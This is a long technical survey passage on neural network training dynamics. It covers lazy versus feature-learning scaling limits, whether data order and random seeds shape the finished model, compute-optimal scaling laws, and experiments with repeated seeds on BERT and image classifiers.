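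Experiments by Lee and colleagues support the theory under its own conditions. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, varying the width n. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers. The change in the kernel fell at a rate closer to 1/n than to the 1/√n that the theorem allows. A convolutional residual network with 1,024 channels per layer (channels are the counterpart of units) also behaved much like its linearised version when both learned from all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

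Lee and colleagues used small learning rates in these comparisons. They also found that the approximation error fell with width but rose with the number of training examples, so a larger dataset requires a wider network for the same accuracy of approximation.

The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on the loss. With squared loss, training has an end point, where the outputs equal the targets, but with cross-entropy some outputs keep growing. Lee and colleagues found that the approximation became much worse late in training if the network and its linear model had already diverged before this steady growth began.

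### What linearity removes

In the small linear example, input A is (1, 0, 0) with target 1, and input B is (1, 1, 0) with target 0. If the first two weights start at zero, continued training on both inputs brings them to (1, −1), whichever input came first.

That changes if training fits one example completely, then fits the other without returning to the first. Training on A first moves the weights to (1, 0). The prediction for B is then 1 instead of 0, and fitting B subtracts 0.5 from each weight, giving (0.5, −0.5). In the reverse order, the initial weights already fit B, and training on A then moves them to (1, 0). The two orders produce different models, each of which is wrong on the example it was trained on first.

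Continued training on A and B removes the difference. From (0.5, −0.5), another pass over A and then B gives (0.75, −0.75), and each further pass halves the remaining distance to (1, −1). Linearity by itself therefore removes only the order dependence that would otherwise persist through continued training on all the data.

The same reasoning covers a linearised network of any size. Every gradient step moves the weights along the feature vectors ∇f₀ of the examples in the batch, so the total movement is always some combination of the training examples' feature vectors. If K has no zero eigenvalue on the training data, only one combination fits all the targets. In the small example, it is twice A's input minus B's, which is (1, −1, 0). With X for the training inputs and Y for their targets, the finished function is

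f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

This formula has no term for the order of the data. But before training converges, order still matters for any two examples with nonzero K(x, z), for the same reason it mattered for overlapping inputs in the earlier two-step calculation.

This argument fits gradient descent with momentum better than it fits AdamW. With momentum, the steps are still combinations of the same feature vectors. AdamW's rescaling can take the weights outside those combinations, so the formula may not hold even if the network is perfectly linear.

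Slow convergence may be the more serious limitation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, forced image classifiers into the linear regime and trained them on CIFAR-10 until test accuracy stopped improving. A linearised version of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached only 61.0% accuracy on its training images, and a linearised residual network reached 55.0%. They traced this to poor conditioning, meaning that some of the kernel's eigenvalues are so small that the corresponding errors barely shrink. These runs never reached the state the formula describes, so their results could in principle still have depended on order.

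### What linearity leaves in place

The third weight in the small example keeps its random starting value however long training lasts, because both training inputs have zero in the third position. Two runs with different seeds agree on the training data but give different outputs for an input such as (0, 0, 1).

In a wide network, the random starting function f₀ plays the same role. The part of the finished function that depends on it is

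f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X).

The part of a trained network's prediction that depends on the random seed is zero on every training input and usually not zero elsewhere. It persists at infinite width because the 1/√n scaling keeps the starting output's typical size the same at every width. Lee and colleagues derived the resulting spread of predictions at infinite width and compared it with 100 trained networks of width 8,192. On inputs interpolated between two training images, the mean and spread of the networks' predictions closely followed the derived curves throughout training.

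This remaining seed dependence is easy to remove. In some of their experiments, Chizat and colleagues gave every hidden unit a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight. The pairs cancel at the start, so f₀ is zero everywhere. An infinitely wide linear network that starts this way, and trains with gradient descent to convergence on squared loss, has neither seed dependence nor order dependence. A finite network's kernel still varies slightly with the seed. Lee and colleagues measured the difference between a finite network's starting kernel and the infinite-width kernel, and found that it shrank as 1/√n, more slowly than the kernel's change during training did.

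Training on early data can leave an offset in the same way. If a network first fits one dataset and then trains only on another, the function it learned in the first phase replaces f₀ in the formula. The second phase corrects that function on the new examples and changes it on other inputs only to the extent that K connects them to those examples. In the small example, the model trained on A and then B still outputs half the correct value on A.

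Lazy networks do not carry improved features from one phase of training to the next. Developers often pretrain a network, discard its last layer and train a new one on a different task, expecting the earlier layers to supply useful features. Yang and Hu showed that in the kernel limit this gives the same result as starting from random weights, even if the second phase trains the whole network and not just the new layer. If developers keep the last layer, the first phase can still help, because the function the network learned carries over.

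### Scalings that keep the features moving

The linear argument depends on the factor 1/√n in front of the sum. Suppose the factor is 1/n instead, and the learning rate is n times larger to compensate. The gradient for each weight now has size 1/n, so each step moves the weight by an amount that does not shrink with width. Each unit's contribution to the output still changes by about 1/n, so the output changes at the same speed as before. But training now changes how every hidden unit responds to its inputs, and the terms in the tangent kernel change by amounts that do not shrink as the network widens.

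Width alone therefore does not make a network lazy. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model, including a small one, trains lazily if its output starts near zero and a large enough constant multiplies it. For squared loss, they measured how far a model is from this condition by

κ = ‖f₀ − Y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²,

where Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its weights at the start. A small κ means that the model can remove its error before its gradients change appreciably. In a two-layer network with factor α(n) in front of the sum, κ is at most of order 1/√n + 1/(nα(n)). With α(n) = 1/√n, both terms vanish as the network widens. With α(n) = 1/n, the second term stays at 1 and the guarantee of laziness fails.

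One experiment compared the scaling factors 1/√n and 1/n on an artificial task in which a network with three hidden units generated the targets from 100-dimensional inputs. As the trained networks grew wider, those scaled by 1/√n generalised poorly, while the test error of those scaled by 1/n stayed relatively close to zero.

Yang and Hu extended the comparison to networks of any depth. They considered every way of scaling the weights, starting variances and learning rates by powers of width, excluding those under which the network becomes unstable or learns nothing. At infinite width, each remaining scaling either changes the features of the last hidden layer or reduces training to a fixed kernel, but not both. They proved this for two types of smooth nonlinear function and expect it to hold more generally. They also proposed the maximal update parametrisation (μP), a scaling in which every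 layer learns as much as it can without becoming unstable. For a two-layer network, μP is equivalent to the 1/n scaling above.

A feature-learning network of infinite width starts with an output of exactly zero, because the sum of n random terms has size √n, and dividing it by n leaves 1/√n, which approaches zero as n grows. Its later outputs are also the same for every random choice of starting weights, provided that the data arrive in the same order. Random shuffling can still change these outputs, because it changes the order of the data and training is nonlinear.

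The two small examples show the nonlinearity. Yang and Hu give exact equations for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, under μP. If such a network has a single output and trains on A alone in the first phase, with infinitely small steps, the equations imply that the kernel of A with itself is 2√(1 + f²), where f is the output on A. The kernel starts at 2 and reaches 2.83 once the network fits the target of 1. In the lazy version of the same network, the kernel stays at 2.

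The change also affects what the network learns next. In the lazy version, an error on B moves the first two effective weights equally, whether or not the network has already learned A. In the feature-learning version, the split is even only before the network learns A. Afterwards, the first step on B puts about 54% of the correction on the first weight and 46% on the second, because the network has already learned to use the first input.

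In this example the effect is still temporary, because continued training on both A and B brings the weights to (1, −1) regardless of the path they take. The learned function can differ permanently only if training can reach more than one solution to the task, as in the matrix-completion experiment, where training first on a rank-10 task impaired later learning of a rank-5 table.

Yang and Hu informally describe a more extreme case, in which two infinitely wide networks in the feature-learning limit compute the same function but learn differently from the same data. Both networks output zero on every input. One is at the start of training. In the other, earlier training with a very large learning rate has pushed every unit into the range where it outputs zero and has no gradient. The next training step changes only the first network. This cannot happen in the lazy limit, where the current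 outputs and the fixed kernel determine all further training.

| | Lazy limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of a two-layer sum | 1/√n | 1/n, with a learning rate n times larger |
| Movement of each weight | Shrinks as 1/√n | Does not shrink |
| Output before training | Random | Zero |
| Tangent kernel | Fixed | Changes with what the network learns |
| Effect of the random starting weights | Remains away from the training data | None |
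| Effect of data order after fitting all the examples | None, for gradient descent on squared loss | Can remain |

### Which limit describes ordinary networks

Lee and colleagues thought that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in the linear regime, given how well the linearised models matched their experiments. Chizat and colleagues concluded the opposite from accuracy on CIFAR-10.

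| Method | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Residual network, linearised | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.7% |
| Linear method on fixed, hand-designed features | 82.3% |
| Linear method on random features | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 89.7% |
| Residual network, ordinary training | 91.0% |

Because the linearised networks did worse even than other methods that learn no features, Chizat and colleagues argued that networks that perform well must be far from the lazy limit. The comparison probably overstates how much feature learning contributes, because the linearised networks failed to fit their training data. Another group had reached 77.4% with a linearised network designed to avoid that problem. That is still well below what ordinary training achieved, and the ordinary networks could be trained without being lazy.

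Developers typically omit the explicit factor 1/√n, make the starting weights smaller in wide layers instead, and use one learning rate for all the layers. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes that the initial kernel then grows without limit as the network widens. A constant learning rate would make the outputs diverge, so in theory the rate should fall as 1/n. Yang and Hu showed that this rate leads to the lazy limit.

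In practice, the best learning rate commonly falls as about 1/√n rather than the theoretical 1/n, according to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025). When width grows a hundredfold, the best learning rate therefore falls by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

Haas and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss function. With squared loss, the error explodes when the outputs do, and training breaks down. Cross-entropy converts the outputs into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the gradients stay bounded even as the outputs grow with width. They proved that deep networks trained by plain gradient descent with cross-entropy remain trainable when the learning rate falls as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the width. At that rate, every hidden layer keeps learning features at infinite width.

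They also checked whether the gap between theory and practice came from effects of finite size that build up over many layers or long training runs. This is unlikely, because the gap was larger in shallow networks trained for a single pass over the data. Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy, so there is little reason to expect width alone to make them lazy.

### Linear steps and linear runs

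With a small learning rate, a network is almost linear over a single training step, because any smooth function is almost straight over a short enough distance. It can still be far from linear over the whole run. For the whole run to be linear, the gradients of the network's output must stay the same from the first step to the last.

In the earlier example, the leading pathway contributes u = a², where a starts at 0.1 and ends near 0.995. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises u by about 0.0002, and the linear approximation is off by only half a per cent of this change. Using the linear approximation at the starting weights for the whole run gives a final u of 0.189, whereas the true value is 0.990.

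Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, measured the same difference in a network with three layers of width 200, trained to distinguish the digits 3 and 5 in 1,000 images. One approximation expanded the network once, around its starting weights, as the lazy theory does. The other expanded it again at every step and added up the predicted changes. With small learning rates, the step-by-step version had negligible error and was orders of magnitude more accurate than the single expansion. It needed smaller learning rates with AdamW than with plain gradient descent, because AdamW takes larger steps.

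In the step-by-step version, the trained network is the starting function plus a sum of corrections, each computed with the kernel at that step. If the kernel never changes, the sum simplifies to the formula above, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result at convergence. But if the kernel changes, each correction can depend on all the steps before it, so good agreement with the step-by-step version is not evidence against path-dependence.

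According to Jeffares and colleagues, the kernels of practical networks generally change during training. They cite experiments that Fort and others published in 2020 and theoretical work from the same year. If the kernel changes, the simplest argument for path-independence no longer applies, but this doesn't show that the finished network depends on its path. Two runs could pass through different kernels and arrive at the same function, much as the feature-learning network above does when it returns to both A and B.

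### Do wide networks follow the same course?

If ordinary networks approached the lazy limit as they grew, the kernel would change less during training in wider networks. If they approached a feature-learning limit, networks of different widths would change in similar ways during training.

In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tracked the sharpness of the loss, rescaled to allow for width, as networks of different widths trained under both kinds of scaling. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 under μP, sharpness rose along nearly the same curve at every width and settled close to the stability limit of 2/η. Under the scaling that leads to the lazy limit, wider networks reached lower sharpness.

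They traced the rise to the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, which keeps changing at any width under μP but becomes fixed under the lazy scaling. Some of the results also held for larger models, including the language model GPT-2. The consistency is useful in practice because the learning rate that works best in a small network also works best in a large one.

The result bears on the effect Kim and Lee described, in which large steps gradually undo an early imbalance between pathways. That effect requires the sharpness to reach 2/η. Greater width apparently does not stop the sharpness from reaching this value in feature-learning networks, but it might in the lazy limit.

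Other quantities were less consistent across widths. Noci and colleagues used a network of width 4,096 as a stand-in for infinite width and compared narrower networks with it. The gap in loss grew with training time raised to a power above 0.6, and the gap in the kernel's largest eigenvalue grew roughly as the square of training time. They also cite a 2023 study by Vyas and others, which found that feature-learning networks of different widths train consistently at first but differ significantly on harder tasks or in longer runs.

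These comparisons vary width, not training history, so they do not measure path-dependence directly. They suggest that widening a feature-learning network makes its training easier to predict from that of a slightly narrower network, but does not make the network linear. The gaps between networks of different widths grow during training, which limits what small experiments can establish about large models, because path-dependence concerns the finished network.

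## What happens when data grows with the model

The theorems about very wide networks assume a fixed dataset as the width grows. Developers of language models usually increase both dataset size and width, and they start from datasets that are enormous compared with the width of any network. Whether a network still becomes lazy then depends on how far its weights have to move to fit the extra data.

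### How far the weights have to move

For a linearised network, the squared distance that the weights travel to fit the training data is

S = (Y − f₀(X))ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

where X, Y, f₀ and K mean the same as in the earlier formula for the finished function. In the small linear example, fitting A alone takes the weights from zero to (1, 0, 0), so S is 1. Fitting both A and B takes them to (1, −1, 0), so S is 2. An extra example can never reduce S, because it adds a condition that the weights have to meet.

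In a network with one hidden layer of n units, the number of weights is proportional to n, so under the 1/√n scaling a typical weight moves by about √(S/n). For a fixed dataset, S approaches a constant as the network widens, so this movement shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in lazy training.

When the targets are pure noise, S grows at least in proportion to the number of examples. If the developer adds examples in proportion to the number of weights, √(S/n) doesn't shrink, and greater width no longer makes the network lazier. But with a smooth, simple target, S can level off, and the network can become lazy even though its dataset keeps growing. So the counter-argument holds only if fitting the new examples keeps requiring the weights to move further.

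This estimate is rough because it uses the linear formula to find where that formula stops being accurate. But it is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that the linear approximation gets worse as the number of training examples rises.

### From two tokens per weight to thousands

The rule that data should grow with the model dates from 2022. Before then, developers followed a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and others, which recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as many tokens for every tenfold increase in computation. Most of the largest models of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size, which was fairly close to the fixed dataset in the theorems.

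Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods fitted the final loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a trade between the two. All three methods gave nearly the same answer: the best N grows as the computation to the power 0.46 to 0.50, and the best D as the computation to the power 0.50 to 0.54. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore calls for roughly ten times the weights and ten times the tokens.

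As a test, a model called Chinchilla was trained with the same total compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per weight became the usual rule of thumb for compute-optimal training.

Developers later trained small models well past that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute and leaves out the compute needed to run the model. A small model trained for much longer than the rule recommends takes more compute to train than a larger model of the same quality, but less to run.

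| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | All | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | All | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | All | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | About 36 trillion | About 1,180 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | Over 32 trillion | Over 110 |
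| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Over 32 trillion | Over 20 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to models that use every weight on every token, so it isn't obvious whether to count all the weights here or only those each token uses. Counting only the weights in use makes the ratios far higher, about 10,900 for the Qwen model and over 650 even for the largest DeepSeek model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the Qwen figures, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the sizes of the DeepSeek models.

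The two DeepSeek models complicate the counter-argument's premise. One has 5.6 times as many weights as the other, but DeepSeek gives the same figure for both, more than 32 trillion tokens, so data hardly grew with size within that family. In Harwani and Zheng's language-model experiments, the data also grew less than the model did, only about 4.8-fold while the weights grew tenfold.

But the theorem also requires the dataset to be small relative to the width, and in practice datasets are far too large. The larger DeepSeek model has a width of 7,168 and the smaller one 4,096, so each trained on more than 4 billion tokens per unit of width. Even when a developer holds the data constant across a family of models, the dataset is far larger than any used in the experiments that support the theory.

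### When chance variation dominates the error

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured how much data it takes before a finite network stops behaving like an infinitely wide one. They used an artificial task in which the inputs were points on a sphere and the target was a polynomial in the position along one random direction. Most of the networks had three layers of weights. Under the lazy scaling, an infinitely wide network's error on this task falls as 1/P², where P is the number of training examples.

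For each setting, they combined 20 random training sets with 20 random initialisations, giving 400 trained networks. They averaged the outputs of the 20 networks that shared a training set. Averaging cancels chance differences between initialisations, so the drop in error shows how much of the original error came from the random starting weights. They defined the critical sample size as the number of examples at which the starting weights account for more than half of the total error.

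The critical sample size grew roughly as the square root of width. This is because the part of the error due to the starting weights falls with width n as about 1/n, regardless of the number of examples P, while the part that all the networks share falls as 1/P². The two parts are equal when P is about √n.

If a developer makes such a network ten times wider at the same depth, the number of weights grows about 100-fold, because each middle layer connects n units to n units. If the data increases in proportion, it also grows about 100-fold, while the critical sample size grows only about 3.2-fold. A network whose data was at the critical sample size before now has about 32 times the new critical sample size.

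This threshold describes chance variation in a toy regression task, and it isn't evidence of order dependence in language models. The networks trained on every example at every step, so there was no data order to vary. The threshold also concerns the share of the error due to the starting weights, which can rise even when the networks differ from each other no more than before. If that part of the error stays at 0.01 while the error common to all the networks falls from 0.09 to 0.01, the starting weights' share rises from 10% to 50%.

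The square-root growth also depends on the task. Atanasov and colleagues expect that if the infinite-width error falls as P^−r, the threshold will grow as n^(1/r), and they note that r is often below 2 on realistic tasks. If r is small enough, the threshold would grow faster than proportional data.

| How the infinite-width error falls | Rise in the threshold when width grows tenfold | Position of a dataset that grows 100-fold |
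|---|---|---|
| 1/P² | 3.2 times | 32 times further beyond the threshold |
| 1/P | 10 times | 10 times further beyond it |
| 1/√P | 100 times | Unchanged |
| 1/P^0.25 | 10,000 times | Falls behind it by a factor of 100 |

So on tasks where performance improves slowly, chance would account for a smaller share of the error in a larger model trained on proportionally more data. The last rows are extrapolations based on the error due to chance continuing to fall as 1/n, which it may not do in long training runs.

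Atanasov and colleagues also varied how lazy their networks were by changing the output scale. At every dataset size, the networks that learned features had less of this chance variation than the lazy ones. Feature learning also raised the critical sample size. It aligns the kernel with the target, and with a small enough starting scale this happens in nearly the same way from every initialisation. So, contrary to a common assumption, seed dependence need not increase even if more data does keep networks out of the lazy regime. However, this task had only one relevant direction, so networks had little opportunity to learn different features.

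### Finite width over a long run

Increasing width also helps less as training continues. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved a model in which this happens even though the features never change. The target is a sum of many modes, ordered from easiest to hardest to learn. A model of size N can use only N random mixtures of these modes. Gradient descent learns mode k after a time proportional to k^b, so by time t it has learned about t^(1/b) modes. The part of the target beyond the first k modes shrinks as k^−c.

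Early in training, the gap between a model of size N and an infinitely large one shrinks as 1/N on every task. Late in training, it shrinks as N^−c in the usual case, because the model is now limited by the number of modes it can represent. In their simulations with c = 0.5, a tenfold increase in size cuts the early gap by a factor of 10 but the late gap by a factor of only about 3.2. They estimated c at about 0.15 for linearised residual networks on CIFAR-5M, a set of millions of generated images. At that value, the same increase would cut the late gap by a factor of only 1.4.

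Compute-optimal training makes this more important because it trains larger networks for longer. In this model, the best training time grows as N^b, where N is the network's size. The estimate of b for the image networks was about 2, so doubling the size would require about four times as many steps.

Because the model is linear, data order would have no effect after an unlimited run on all the data, so the slow approach to infinite width is not path-dependence. Bordelon and colleagues also compared averaging several small models with training one large model using the same total compute, and found that the large model did better. Averaging removes only the differences between seeds, and much of a small model's disadvantage is error that all small models share because none of them has the capacity for the harder modes.

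*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024), a second paper by the same three researchers, studies a model whose features change during training. A constant γ controls how quickly they change, and γ = 0 gives the lazy limit. In that limit, the loss of an infinitely large model falls with training time as t^−s, where s measures how well the starting kernel suits the task. If s is below 1, feature learning raises the exponent from s to 2s/(1 + s). For s = 0.5, the new exponent is about 0.67, so cutting the loss tenfold takes about 32 times as much training instead of 100 times. If s is above 1, feature learning may lower the loss but does not change the exponent. The exponent for model size stays the same in either case.

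The boundary at s = 1 matches the one implied by the estimate of weight movement. When s is above 1, a linearised network can reproduce the whole target with finite weight movement, so S levels off as the number of examples grows, but when s is below 1, S grows without limit. The paper argues that s is usually below 1 for real datasets. In tests, nonlinear networks trained on a million generated images of digits closely followed the predicted exponent. On CIFAR-5M they followed it at first but later improved faster than predicted, perhaps because real networks can form features that the model does not allow.

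The theory also gives the time at which the new exponent takes over, roughly γ^(−(1+s)/(1−s)). A nearly lazy network eventually leaves the lazy regime on a hard task, but larger models may not train for long enough to get there. Suppose that γ falls as 1/n, which is about how Lee and colleagues saw the kernel's movement shrink under the lazy scaling, and that training time grows in proportion to the number of weights, as n². For s = 0.5, the switching time grows as n³, faster than training time, so wider networks would finish training further inside the lazy regime. For s = 0.2, it grows only as n^1.5, so wider networks would train further past the switch. Training time grows faster than the switching time whenever s is below 1/3, and the estimates for CIFAR-5M imply an s of about 0.075.

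This calculation extrapolates far from a toy model, but it suggests that the counter-argument can hold even for networks with the lazy scaling if the task is hard enough. Under a feature-learning scaling, γ doesn't shrink with width, so the network never needs to escape the lazy regime. The theory doesn't establish path-dependence in either case.

### Loss curves that coincide

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when model size and training time grow together. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with about 10 million to 80 million weights. The models learned to predict the next token in either generated images or records of chess games. All of them used μP, the feature-learning scaling described earlier, and each trained for the compute-optimal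 number of tokens for its size. On the chess data, that number grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of weights.

They then rescaled every loss curve. The horizontal axis became the fraction of training completed. For the vertical axis, they subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, then divided by the value that remained at the end of the run. After rescaling, curves from models of all sizes coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the differences between sizes later in the run became smaller than the random variation between seeds at a single size.

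Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose the loss after t tokens in a model with p weights is L₀ + t^−μ + p^−ν. Compute-optimal training keeps the last two terms in a fixed ratio r at the end of the run, whatever the model's size. At a fraction x of the way through, the rescaled loss is then

(r x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1),

which does not contain p. Making the data grow faster than the optimum, with an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.02 on the chess task, destroyed the match. So did using the same learning rate at every width in a separate set of regression networks.

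By contrast, networks of different widths trained for the same number of steps start out alike and then drift apart. Qiu and colleagues take the match as evidence that training approaches a joint limit as size and data grow together, and that in this limit it stays consistent from start to finish. At least at these scales, there is no sign that larger models train in a different way.

A predictable loss curve does not show that training is equally path-dependent at every size, or that it is not path-dependent at all. The loss is an average over many predictions, and the two-pathway network reaches the same loss whether it relies mostly on colour or on shape. A set of models could therefore follow one loss curve perfectly even if half of them relied mostly on colour and the other half on shape.

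The rescaling can also hide a lasting effect of history on the loss itself. If an unlucky start raised a run's remaining loss by 5% from the midpoint onwards, dividing by the final value would remove that difference completely. Qiu and colleagues say the very close match depends on this division, because random deviations late in a run are strongly correlated with the deviation at the end. Rescaling therefore works well for detecting badly chosen training settings but poorly for detecting lasting effects of history.

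We also can't tell from coinciding curves whether the features moved. The derivation needs only a sum of two power laws, and the linear model with fixed features produces approximately that. The curves for a family of entirely lazy networks should therefore coincide too, if training time is scaled correctly.

The study's measurement of gradient noise bears on seed dependence. This noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch. Relative to the remaining loss, it was nearly the same at every model size when models were compared at the same fraction of training. The measurement does not show how much of the noise's effect remained in the finished models, and the study did not vary the order of the data or the content of the first phase.

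### How more data can erase early accidents

The matrix-completion experiment by Kleinman and colleagues showed that more data can also reduce path-dependence. The added data provides evidence against whatever the network happened to learn first. Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label but disagree in one example in 10,000. A training set of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no disagreements, and then nothing in the data counts against the feature learned first. A set of a million examples contains about 100 disagreements.

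These rare examples have a disproportionate influence. With cross-entropy, an example that the network gets confidently wrong, with an output of −5, contributes about 148 times as much to the gradient as one it gets right with an output of 5. So the feature that gradient starvation had held back again receives a strong signal on examples where the leading feature fails.

In the linear model of scaling, if early training on other data leaves an error in mode k, later training removes that error at the same rate as it learns the mode, over a time proportional to k^b. With b = 2, training for 100 times as long removes the errors from ten times as many modes. Under compute-optimal training, the number of modes cleared in this way grows in proportion to model size. Large models should therefore lose early errors about common, well-evidenced patterns, but there will always be rarer patterns that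 the run has not reached.

The effect of random batches fades too. In the model with moving features, the part of the loss due to batch noise falls faster than the rest on hard tasks, so it doesn't affect the final scaling. Bordelon and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier experiments in which batch noise made little difference to training with fresh data. If realistic tasks are hard in this sense, the random order of the data should have little effect on a large model's loss, though perhaps more on the particular features it learns.

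A network can forget what it learned early in training and still be affected by it. Harwani and Zheng first trained image classifiers on random labels. The classifiers had largely forgotten those labels by the end of training, but the narrow ones still did worse on the later task. Very long pretraining may also make a model less able to learn new material afterwards. And if two solutions both fit all of the extra data, the early part of training still determines which one the network reaches.

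### Measurements that would separate the two effects

An experiment that only enlarges the model and the dataset together can't tell these effects apart. Separating them would require varying width and data independently and, at each combination, training networks with different first phases but the same total data. The experiment would then compare how often the trained networks disagree on held-out inputs, especially those on which the candidate features give different answers. Loss alone would miss most of this disagreement. Measuring disagreement as a share of the error would also be misleading, because that share can rise even when the disagreement does not.

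If the first phase of training stays at 1 billion tokens while the total grows from 10 billion to 100 billion, its share falls from 10% to 1%, and its influence may fall for that reason alone. Keeping the first phase at 10% of the total makes the early data grow in proportion to the later data that counteracts it. Running both versions would show how much of any decline in influence comes from the smaller share.

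A further comparison would keep the number of training steps the same and vary only the number of distinct examples, by repeating a smaller dataset. If additional information from the data removes chance differences from early in training, disagreement should fall much more with new examples than with repeated ones. If training time matters instead, new and repeated examples should have similar effects.

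Researchers can test the influence of the lazy regime at a fixed network size and dataset by multiplying the network's output by a constant and measuring how far the tangent kernel moves. If leaving the lazy regime preserves early history, forcing networks back into it should make those with different first phases disagree less, provided they all still fit the training data. Atanasov and colleagues ran a grid of this kind for random starting weights and found that the lazier networks varied more. Repeating it with ordered data would show whether early history behaves the same way.

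## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

The most direct way to measure seed dependence is to train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and compare the results. Networks trained with different seeds usually reach nearly the same accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data, but they can follow quite different rules on inputs for which the training data does not determine the correct output.

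### Equal accuracy, different rules

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

On ordinary test examples, two of the 100 models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This gives the wrong answer when the second sentence swaps the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

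| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences with the roles reversed | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the last three. Every model failed on passives, so results do not vary between seeds on every unfamiliar input. They varied most where the training data left more than one rule plausible and the runs did not all learn the same one. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated too.

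Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether these models form separate groups. They took the weights θ_A and θ_B of two models and measured the loss L along the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B).

If the barrier is about zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by a variant of this measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. McCoy's 100 models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between the two.

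The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy on the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster, although the two clusters had similar accuracy on MNLI (83.9% and 84.4%). Models in the smaller cluster largely ignored word order. Those in the larger cluster also used shortcuts, but ones that require some grasp of grammar, such as assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it.

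The other two tasks gave weaker results. Among 100 models that judged whether two questions were duplicates, cluster membership predicted performance on a diagnostic set, but the clusters averaged only 0.436 and 0.424 on it. Among 48 models that judged grammaticality, one model stood apart from the rest and generalised better.

Juneja and colleagues also followed the duplicate-question models during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly separated from the other cluster. This matches Hebbar and Hubinger's claim D that networks stay in the group they entered early. It also suggests that checking a model partway through fine-tuning could help predict which shortcuts it will end up using, at least for models not close to the boundary.

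Juneja and colleagues also tried training the new classifier first, with BERT's own weights frozen, and only then training the whole network. This nearly removed the clusters and greatly reduced the barriers between the finished models. The first stage is a convex problem, so every run should reach about the same classifier whatever its seed. Much of the seed dependence therefore seems to come from the short period when a random classifier is sending gradients into the pretrained network.

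### How much of the variation is noise

Results for image classifiers are more reassuring. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across seeds. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

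Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves to check whether the highest-scoring seeds had produced better networks. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so picking the best seed would gain almost nothing on new images.

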